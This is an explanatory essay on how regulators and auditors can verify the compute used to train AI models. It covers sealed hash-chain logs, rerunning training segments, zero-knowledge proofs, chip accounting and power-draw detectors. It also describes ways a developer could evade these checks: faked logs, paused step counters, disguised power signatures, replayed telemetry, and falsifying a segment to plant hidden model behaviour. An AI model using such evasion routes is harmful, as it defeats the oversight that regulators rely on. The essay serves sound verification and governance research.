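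The rules for a full investigation go further than the documentation duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lists source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, and allows for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The list again omits training logs and compute records, but it is open-ended, and a developer's engineers can normally read both. The only provision on logging in the article on access lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the Commission looked at.

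The regulation also requires any information a developer submits in response to the Commission's preliminary findings to be "correct, complete and not misleading". The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on incomplete or incorrect information. A developer that gets a false account past the auditor in 2026 therefore has to keep it consistent for years, as staff leave and new documents come to light.

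### Auditors under the White House accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

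None of these commitments mentions training logs or compute records. The White House says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which concerns how a model behaves once it exists. An auditor might well ask to see a training log, but the published commitments do not oblige the company to hand it over. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

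The auditors will also work for the companies they audit. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract between that expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that takes one of the six companies as a client this December would have such a contract to declare. The accord could still help with cross-checking if the auditors it brings in keep their own copies of what they see, since a developer would then have to keep its account consistent with one more party's records.

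### The price of a consistent lie

Erben and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect fraud. To check the developer's numbers directly, the regulator or a third party trusted by both sides would need access to the hardware. The method also does not cover runs that the developer never declares. For those, Erben and colleagues turn to data from cloud providers and maps of large computing clusters.

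The developer of a run like Llama's could understate its compute with little effort by declaring 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 17 days instead of 67. Both formulas would then give about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. If the developer calculated its energy use from that false total, the energy figure would match too.

Erben and colleagues propose adding more checks. The two false numbers would go undetected in a short declaration, but the developer would have to falsify much more if the auditor asked for other records. The developer would have to remove about three-quarters of the steps from the training log, keep the loss falling smoothly to its final value, and change the dates on the saved copies of the model. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3. At that rate, there would be more than 500 failures in 67 days but fewer than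 140 in 17, so the developer would also have to hide hundreds of restarts and repairs. The finished model would also perform suspiciously well for its declared compute.

A developer that falsifies its records could also be reported by engineers, accountants or data-centre staff, who each know part of what happened. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act.

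Cross-checking makes lying harder, but how much harder depends on who holds the records. A developer could write software that generates a false log of any length, including plausible failures, so ten documents from one company's servers may be little harder to fake than two. A repair company's invoices or an electricity supplier's meter readings would be harder to fake, because the developer would need outsiders to lie as well. Carter's evidence from the smallest casket in the Treasury was convincing for a similar reason, since the scribe who wrote its docket had not built its compartments.

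The amount of detail in the records also matters, and Erben and colleagues somewhat weaken their check by asking for less of it. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails roughly every half hour, and they think logs for every chip would overwhelm a regulator. They suggest accepting just the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time. This would save everyone a lot of work, but a developer can invent three figures far more easily than the records of 100,000 chips.

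An auditor could ask for averages covering the whole run and then demand full logs for a few days chosen at random. The developer would not know which days it had to falsify until the request arrived. But it could then rewrite the logs for those days before handing them over, unless somebody had already locked in their contents.

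## The case for sealing records as they are made

An auditor who asks for the logs of a few random days needs to know that nobody has rewritten them since they were made. The Egyptians used a cord and a seal to show whether a box had been tampered with. The Met's *Seal impression* catalogues a seal of this kind, a lump of clay stamped with Tutankhamun's throne name.

Carter learned from the broken seals in the Treasury only that someone had opened the boxes. An intact seal is more useful. In the 1923–24 season he found one on the doors of the second gilded shrine around the king's coffins (recorded in the Tutankhamun Spatial Archive's *Seal and cord from second inner shrine*). From that seal alone he could conclude, without a list of the contents, that no thief had gone any further.

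An official with the right ring could open a sealed box, take what he wanted and press a new seal into fresh clay. A developer that keeps its own logs could likewise rewrite them, so supporters of sealing want it to give an outsider a code for each entry soon after writing it. An auditor could then use the codes to detect later changes. Supporters argue that a self-kept list can be trustworthy if its author commits to it before having a reason to change it. Halfway through a run, a developer may not know that the run will cross a legal threshold or that an auditor will ask about that week.

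### A chain of four entries

The digital seal relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and finding a second file with the same code should take more computing power than anyone has. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple logging program that uses a standard hash function, SHA-256, to link entries into a *hash chain*. The program computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code, and begins the chain with the fixed word "GENESIS".

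Here is such a chain for a short training log, with invented codes of four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Entry | Contents | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 10,000; loss 2.41; 4,096 chips | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Step 20,000; loss 2.23; 4,096 chips | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Step 30,000; loss 2.12; 4,096 chips | b05a | 3f98 |
| 4 | Step 40,000; loss 2.05; 4,096 chips | 3f98 | e46d |

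Suppose the developer later changes the number of chips in entry 2 to 1,024. An auditor who recomputes the code for that entry gets, say, 91d2 instead of b05a, and knows that someone has changed the entry. If the developer replaces the old code with 91d2, entry 3 fails the check, because its code depends on b05a. Deleting entry 2 also makes entry 3 fail, because entry 3 then follows 7c1e, and entry 3 combined with 7c1e does not give 3f98.

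The developer can repair the chain by recomputing every code from entry 2 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. It can also drop entry 4, and the remaining three entries will still form a valid chain. But in both cases the last code will no longer be e46d, so the chain protects the log only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, already holds e46d. A code lodged this way is called a commitment. A developer that lodges one only at the end of a two-month run has two months to rewrite the log first, and lodging one every hour cuts that time to an hour.

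The code does not reveal the developer's trade secrets, although an outsider could guess a short entry by trying likely values until one matched. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before computing its code. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes lodging codes for the data, the untrained model and the finished model, along with the log's last code and the number of entries. An auditor can then check that the log leads to the model the company released.

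With a plain chain, the auditor needs the whole log to check any one entry. Many designs therefore use a *Merkle tree*. The developer combines the entries' codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains, which the developer lodges. To prove that one entry out of a million was in the log, the developer shows that entry and about twenty codes, and can keep the rest of the log private.

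### Missing stretches

If an engineer switches logging off between steps 20,000 and 40,000, the entries on either side still link up and every code is correct. The auditor notices the gap only if a rule set when entries should appear. With a rule of one entry every 10,000 steps, the missing entry for step 30,000 is obvious.

Counting steps still lets a developer hide work, because the developer controls the counter. It could pause the run at step 25,000, use the chips for something else for three weeks, and resume at step 25,001 with no number missing. A stricter rule would require an entry every hour, whether or not anything is running. The developer would then have to lodge 504 entries for those three weeks. It could skip them, which the auditor would see, or invent them, which would give the auditor some chance of testing the false entries.

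### Rerunning parts of the log

A developer can seal a false entry as easily as a true one. Liu (2026) built a sealed log for small AI agents and warns in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that checking such a record "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

An auditor can test whether a sealed log is true by repeating some of the training. A saved copy of the model, the next batches of data and the settings determine what the next saved copy should be, apart from small rounding differences. The saved copy has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The auditor picks random stretches of training between saved copies, reruns them and compares the results with the log.

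If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* picks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 1 per cent of segments false and 300 checked, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent.

| False segments | 10 checked | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
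|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the auditor reruns it, and that the developer could not predict which segments the auditor would pick. The second assumption depends on the order of events. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer submits its evidence before the public random numbers that determine the picks are generated.

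The formula does not include the length of the run, so the auditor reruns a smaller share of a longer run. For the largest runs, even that share takes a lot of compute. If Meta had saved a copy of Llama 3.1 405B every ten minutes for 67 days, the log would contain 9,648 segments. Rerunning 300 of them would take only 3 per cent of the original compute, but that is 50 hours on a cluster as large as Meta's. The saved copies would fill about 8 petabytes at two bytes per parameter. Shorter segments would reduce the auditor's work but require more saved copies.

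Sampling works best against large lies. If a developer declares 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion by dropping three-quarters of the steps throughout the log, the saved copies will be further apart than the remaining steps could have moved the model, and nearly any segment the auditor reruns will fail. A developer that needs to falsify only one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, is much more likely to escape detection. In a log of 9,648 segments, 300 checks would find the false segment 3 per cent of the time.

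### Tying the log to the chips

The proposal to police large training runs this way comes from Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit took the idea of rerunning segments of training from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for a developer to show that it had trained a particular model. He wanted his scheme to work between rival governments, so he assumed a developer that would cheat whenever it could still appear to comply, and might even spend more on a false log than on the original training.

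Shavit's main addition is a record made by the chips instead of the developer. Software built into each chip would occasionally freeze it, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of that copy. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in a different model just before each copy. The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and saved copies, and gives the inspectors a hash of the transcript. Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript of the run that each hash came from. They rerun segments of that run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the developer's secrets stay there.

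A false transcript would have to produce the exact numbers that were in the chip's memory, which is hard to arrange afterwards. Shavit would make faking one harder by having the developer commit to the data and settings before training, when it cannot know what the model will look like at the moment of the snapshot. He would also require every run to start from random numbers generated from a short seed, which inspectors can check, to stop a developer from cutting off the start of its log and presenting a half-trained model as an untrained one.

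He estimated how many inspections would be needed in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

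This is a blueprint, and Shavit left the design of its central part, a provably secure scheme for checking training by rerunning it, to future work. Researchers had already defeated some earlier schemes of this kind. When he wrote, chip makers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features.

### What the tests found

Newer work has tried sealing and rerunning on real, mostly small, training runs. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientists who have to convince other scientists. They can experiment freely, but before a run that is meant to count, they post a blueprint of the data, the model's design, the settings and the procedure. During training, they commit to the saved copies of the model after each epoch (one pass through the data). The verifier then reruns ten segments of 50 steps each.

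Nguyen and colleagues tested this on image and physics models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In some runs, a simulated cheat trained for only part of the time and filled the rest of the log with its own earlier statistics plus a little noise. No statistical test of the log did much better than chance at telling these runs from honest ones. Rerunning segments worked about as well as the formula predicts.

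| Share of the run invented | Predicted to escape, at most | Escaped in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The excess in the top row is mostly due to chance. Of 45 image-classifier runs with a tenth of the log invented, 22 escaped detection, 21 of them because the verifier's ten picks missed the invented part. The other escape is more worrying because the verifier did pick a partly invented segment. Of that segment's 50 steps, 35 were real, and it passed because the verifier had to tolerate some rounding differences.

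Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if the verifier announces the picks epoch by epoch, a scientist who has seen all ten can invent the rest of the run without being caught. Their tests drew the picks separately and did not include a working public ledger, so the tests support the sampling method more than the complete system.

Xia and colleagues tested a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, but only for 100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They planted three falsehoods in the log: a wrong loss, a wrong figure for the size of an update, and an update that never took place. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but at the eighth the log gave the update as zero and the rerun gave 0.085. Targeted checks caught the other two falsehoods.

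They also tried steering the auditor towards steps with unusual statistics. In a smaller model, this at least halved the audit time when the cheat had raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the cheat had skipped updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer because those steps looked normal. An auditor who checks only the steps that look odd in the log is still relying on the developer's figures, so the auditor should also pick some steps at random.

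*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check a training run while it is under way. For every update, the developer's software adds a signed record to a hash chain, with codes for the data and for the model before and after the update. A random draw selects 1 per cent of updates for an immediate rerun, and the records go to an outside verifier as training continues. The software discards each signing key after one use, so nobody can later sign a different history. The verifier also registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so a developer cannot keep restarting until the draws miss its cheating.

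At this rate of checking, the auditor has the same 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, however long the run is. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they added, removed or swapped as much training text as earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, the system detected the change almost every time. The auditor can also check whether a particular text was absent from the training data, which is usually much harder to establish than its presence.

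The program that makes the draws and signs the records runs on the trainer's own machines, despite the subtitle "trusting the training without trusting the trainer". Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, the use they built it for. But a company trying to hide a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have the staff and the motive to attack the program.

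### Proofs that keep the model secret

Anyone who reruns a segment of training needs access to the model and the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes this need by letting the developer convince the auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The developer commits to the model and the data, rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations, and answers random challenges about them. If the developer did the step incorrectly, its answers will almost certainly fail the auditor's checks.

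Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the same Shenzhen team's review of the field, reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 67-day run on the chips that performed it would take over 180 years.

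*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations take about two minutes to prove, however long training lasted. Because the proof covers only the finished model, an auditor cannot use it to work out how much compute the training used.

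*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed proving only random samples of a training run. The developer would commit to intermediate results at every step, and the auditor would later choose which of them the developer had to prove. The developer could also declare a compute limit before training, such as 10^25 FLOP. Each proof would include a running total of the compute used, and once the total passed the limit, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. This would be a far better way to check the AI Act's threshold than relying on the developer's own statement of how much compute it used.

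Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. Their design does not cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are now common among leading developers.

### The cost of a log that an auditor can check

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Cost to the developer | Cost to the auditor |
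|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100,000–500,000 | Storing up to one epoch of saved copies, plus the chosen segments | 1.5–2.3 times a full retraining |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million–2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Checking a stream of records on one processor core |
| Xia and colleagues, on rerunning | 7 billion | 13–50% more time | 40% of the training time in the 100-step test |
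| Xia and colleagues, on proofs | 3–13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step | Seconds at most |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion (estimate only) | 2–10% of the training budget | Not given separately; all checking under 1% of the budget |

The high figure for Nguyen and colleagues comes mostly from the complete reference training run that the verifier does for the statistical tests. Rerunning the ten segments took less than two seconds.

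Sealing itself adds little time to training. In tests by Xia and colleagues, computing and storing the codes lengthened each step by less than 1 per cent. Almost all the extra time went on making the training exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and each order rounds slightly differently, so an honest rerun can give a slightly different result. The auditor can accept small differences, at the risk of letting through segments like the partly invented one in SciCheck. Otherwise the developer has to fix the order, which slows the chips down. With the order fixed, Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of chip and software, and matched every step exactly.

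Whether developers accept any of this may depend on how much repeatability adds to the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated 1.6 to 8.2 per cent from measurements with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, while Xia and colleagues measured up to 50 per cent when training on longer texts. On a $100 million run, the first estimate would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million and the second up to $50 million.

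### Runs outside the log

A developer may have trained a second model in another building and never logged it, even if it seals its log every hour, no sealed entry is missing, and every segment the auditor reruns is correct. Sealing exposes changes to the record, so it does not reveal a run that was never recorded. SciCheck allows for such runs, since its scientists may train as many models as they like before posting a blueprint.

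In 2023, Shavit encouraged companies to publish hashes of their training transcripts as a first step, but noted that this would not prove they "hadn't also" trained models they did not disclose. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that if every commitment comes from the developer, it could commit to a consistent set of calculations that never took place. They propose that the auditor install devices to record the traffic between the developer's machines, then compare that traffic with the log.

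That helps only on machines the auditor knows about. Shavit's plan therefore includes a register of who owns every advanced chip, starting at the factory, and inspectors who check that the chips are where their owners say they are. With the register, an auditor could use compute accounting to look for chip time missing from the sealed logs.

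## The case for measuring from outside

An auditor looking for missing chip time needs a total to compare the logs with, and a developer that has hidden a run will not supply the right one. Supporters of outside measurement would work out the total from the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. A developer can easily leave a run out of its log, but the run still needs thousands of chips for weeks, and someone has to make and sell those chips and supply their power.

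Nuclear inspectors have long worked on this principle. In 1992 they used it to show that a declaration was wrong, although the government that wrote it controlled the site, the records and the staff.

### North Korea's plutonium

A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and a chemical plant has to separate the plutonium before anyone can put it in a weapon. In May 1992 North Korea first declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, taking about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

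The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped dust from surfaces in the plant. They could date the samples because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any americium in a sample has built up since then. After one year, a sample contains about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. After two years the figure is about 10, and after three about 16.

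North Korea's plutonium samples gave several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have given the same age. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium it was supposedly left over from. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the results suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

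The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, which American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the same year, the physicist Steve Fetter's paper *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993) proposed a way to estimate such totals. The neutrons that make plutonium in a reactor's fuel also strike the permanent parts of its core, such as the graphite blocks in some designs, and change trace elements there. By measuring those changes, an inspector can estimate how many neutrons the reactor has produced over its life, and from that how much plutonium it could have made. This evidence remains even if the operator burns its logbooks, because the graphite is hard to replace. However, the method requires access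 to the core and cannot reveal a reactor that inspectors don't know about.

### Counting chip-hours

The IAEA checks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to AI. An auditor has to confirm that the declared jobs are what the developer claims, that the known data centres did no other large jobs, and that no data centre is missing from the list. To hide a run, a developer needs to defeat only one of these checks.

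Compute accounting is the check on known data centres. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute because AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space in large numbers. By contrast, datasets and algorithms fit on a disk, and electricity and water have many other users.

The accounting has five steps:

1. Count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit the data centre, check each chip's unique identifier, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips in or out unnoticed.
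2. Measure how long the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server.
3. Verify the declared jobs, for instance by rerunning random samples of them.
4. Convert the verified jobs into chip-hours.
5. Subtract those from the total, and compare the remainder with what a forbidden run would need.

The fourth step is harder than it looks. The formula is:

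chip-hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

In the first section's example of 10,000 chips, verified jobs accounted for 18 million of 21.6 million chip-hours, which left too few for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. That example assumed 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer's engineers can reach 50 per cent, the same jobs need only 14.4 million chip-hours. The remaining 7.2 million are enough for the hidden run, which would take 5.6 million at 50 per cent utilisation.

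Baker and colleagues would therefore have the auditor assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, but an honest developer with slower software might then be unable to explain all its chip time. They suggest basing the assumption on what engineers achieve in practice, and even helping a slow developer catch up. They also describe two other ways to do the accounting.

| Method | Measure of total use | What the declared jobs explain | Main difficulty |
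|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient running | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours that efficient software would need for the verified jobs | Utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software |
| Estimate operations from sensors | Operations inferred from power and other readings | Verified operations, with an allowance for repeated calculations | The energy used per operation varies |
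| Match physical patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose power or data traffic fits a verified job | The auditor needs a reliable example of each pattern |

All three reverse the developer's usual incentive. A developer facing a legal threshold wants its declared runs to look small, but under compute accounting it wants them to look large so that they explain more chip time. If an auditor applies both rules to the same figures, the developer can't easily understate or overstate its runs. Baker and colleagues still think the auditor would need to check the declared code for padding, which they expect to be difficult.

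The auditor can also shrink the remainder by showing that some chips could not have taken part in a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers users' text questions, but it could not exchange the large amounts of data needed for conventional training across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the restriction might hinder permitted work with images or video, and new training methods might need less communication between groups.

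*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes measuring inside the data centre, by sealing each chip in an enclosure with a small second processor that could monitor everything going into and out of the chip. These processors could combine their records and certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, or that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody opened the enclosure, it would erase the secret key used to sign the certificates. This would answer the auditor's question better than any outside sensor could, but engineers still have to build enclosures that can withstand a hostile government, and early versions may be less secure.

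### What outsiders can supply

Until such chips exist, an auditor has to assemble the total from records and observations that other people hold.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips a company bought, and so the most computing it could have done with them | Later resales, or what the chips did |
| Cloud bills | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | What the customer ran, or what it rented elsewhere |
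| Customer checks | Who is behind an account, and whether several accounts have the same owner | What the customer ran |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Small sites, or what the computers inside are doing |
| Power readings | Whether a site is active and, with a fast enough meter, whether its load resembles training | The exact number of operations |

Chip sales are the best starting point. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, fewer than 20 factories matter for producing AI chips, which would make a register like Shavit's easier to keep. Chips that companies bought before such a register existed are harder to trace.

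Cloud bills and customer checks work best together. If a developer splits a training run among several providers, customer checks could link its accounts, but each provider would still have to know which of its customers were training a model.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' documents and financial audits as supplements, because a determined government could evade each of them. But a developer that avoids one may still be exposed by another. For example, a company that builds in an unusual place to escape satellites has to hire contractors, who will know where the site is.

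### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls with each step, roughly once a second. Chips that answer users' questions usually don't show this rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In their October 2026 study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this rhythm. A slow chip or a congested cable changes the time each step takes, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses track of a real run. They borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts.

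They tested the detector on simulated data centres, first with operators who did not try to hide and then with eight kinds of disguise, only one of which often defeated it.

| Operator | Time observed | False alarms | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hiding | 5 minutes | 1% | At least 96% |
| Hardest disguise | 5 minutes | 1% | As few as 27% |
| Hardest disguise | 1 hour | 0.1% | 44% |
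| Hardest disguise | 6 hours | 0.1% | 75% |
| Hardest disguise | 24 hours | 0.1% | 87% |

If the auditor acted on every five-minute reading, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because each day has 288 readings. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the readings and raising an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, their method raised three false alarms.

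Watching for longer would not catch everyone. Of the 200 simulated runs with the hardest disguise, 26 lasted the day undetected, and in 25 of those the evidence was not building up at all. But in an experiment on a small language model, the disguise increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93 per cent. If that held for large models, a hidden run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would need about 13 million of the invented chip-hours instead of 7 million, and compute accounting would be more likely to expose it. The power meter and the chip count are therefore more useful together than alone.

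The meter can be fairly ordinary, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection of undisguised runs fell to 33 per cent. The smart meters utilities already use for billing typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow.

All these figures come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of ordinary use and have not checked it against a real site. Companies keep their data on ordinary use private. The results are a good reason to install a meter at a working data centre and try the method, but an auditor should not yet rely on the percentages.

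### Readings closer to the chip

Researchers have tested real hardware at the level of individual chips and servers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs covered training, ordinary AI use and other work such as video processing.

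Their software distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other workloads. When they tested it on previously unseen disguises, accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. It did better on larger jobs, detecting at least 99.6 per cent of training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging because the training runs that matter to regulators use thousands of chips.

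The readings do not reveal the developer's code, model or data, but they are collected by the developer's own software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while the chip did something else. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and assume that a data-centre owner's chips would contain hardware to prevent such tampering. Until chips have that hardware, their method is better suited to a cloud provider checking its customers than to a regulator checking the provider.

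Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor took ten million readings a second, and five seconds of readings were enough to separate training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each with a detector built without data from that disguise. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule designed for the fourth disguise raised the detection rate for it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

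They used a single chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could require a sensor for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### Innocent loads

A site can set off a power alarm without training anything. Kimpson and colleagues' detector responds to a regular cycle in power use, which other programs also have. Running a finished model through a huge batch of test questions may produce a similar cycle, as may a scientific program that repeats the same calculation. Even a chip's own power controls can create a regular ripple.

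Gravitational-wave researchers have the same difficulty with vibrations from their instruments, and they keep a list of known ones to ignore. An auditor could make such a list for each data centre, but the auditor would need access to the site, and an operator that knew what was on the list could exploit it.

Treating an alarm as a reason to ask questions makes more sense. Baker and colleagues describe responses that start with a request for clarification and escalate to a closer investigation of the suspect machines. In extreme cases, the auditor could demand that the operator switch the machines off during the investigation. If the load was a batch of test questions, the developer should be able to produce the answers, and the auditor can rerun some of the questions.

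A correct alarm may be of little use where the law permits some training. A data centre may run small training jobs every day. An auditor enforcing the AI Act's threshold needs to know how much compute a job has used, and the rhythm does not show that.

### From electricity to operations

Every operation uses energy, so the electricity bill should put some limit on the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this in a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, and found that the limit is weak.

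The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues put it at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an Nvidia A100, even when the format is fixed and checked. An auditor who sees a high reading cannot tell whether the declared work used more energy per operation or the chip did extra work.

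They expressed the result as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format.

| What the auditor has | Most hidden work the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| A power meter and a check on the number format | 1.16 |
| Also reruns the declared work, and knows the chip's speed and where it keeps its data | 0.34 |
| Also assumes the hidden work resembles a tested language model | 0.071 |
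| Also assumes the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. That figure is a theoretical worst case. The most that Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide in a test was 0.41, and they used test calculations instead of real training.

If that 0.41 applied to all 10,000 hypothetical chips for 90 days, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, three times the AI Act's threshold. At 0.059, it would be 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. But Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips of one model and have not worked out a limit for a whole data centre.

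The table's second row is also out of reach for now. Nobody has a practical way to check a chip's speed without trusting the operator, and unless the speed is checked, rerunning the declared work barely improves on the first row. An antenna beside the rack might detect the speed, but that still needs research. Auditors can currently get a firmer upper limit by counting the chips and multiplying by their peak speed.

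### What a data centre remembers

This weakness also limits any AI version of Fetter's nuclear archaeology, which estimates a reactor's past plutonium production from its graphite. The best substitute for the graphite is the power company's record of a site's electricity use, which may go back years and which the developer cannot edit. The physics of a given reactor fixes fairly closely how many neutrons go with each gram of plutonium, but no such fixed rate links kilowatt-hours to computing operations. The old bills can therefore show that a data centre was busy, but not how much training it did.

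The chips themselves are less promising. They wear out with use, but Baker and colleagues mention wear only as one of the things that complicate converting power to operations. Two chips of the same age might have done different work, and there is no established way to tell from the silicon which one trained a model.

A trained model's performance gives a rough idea of the compute used to train it. As evidence, the model is more like North Korea's plutonium than the graphite, because an auditor can examine only the samples it obtains. A developer can keep a model on a disk in a drawer or delete it, and failed or abandoned runs may leave no model at all.

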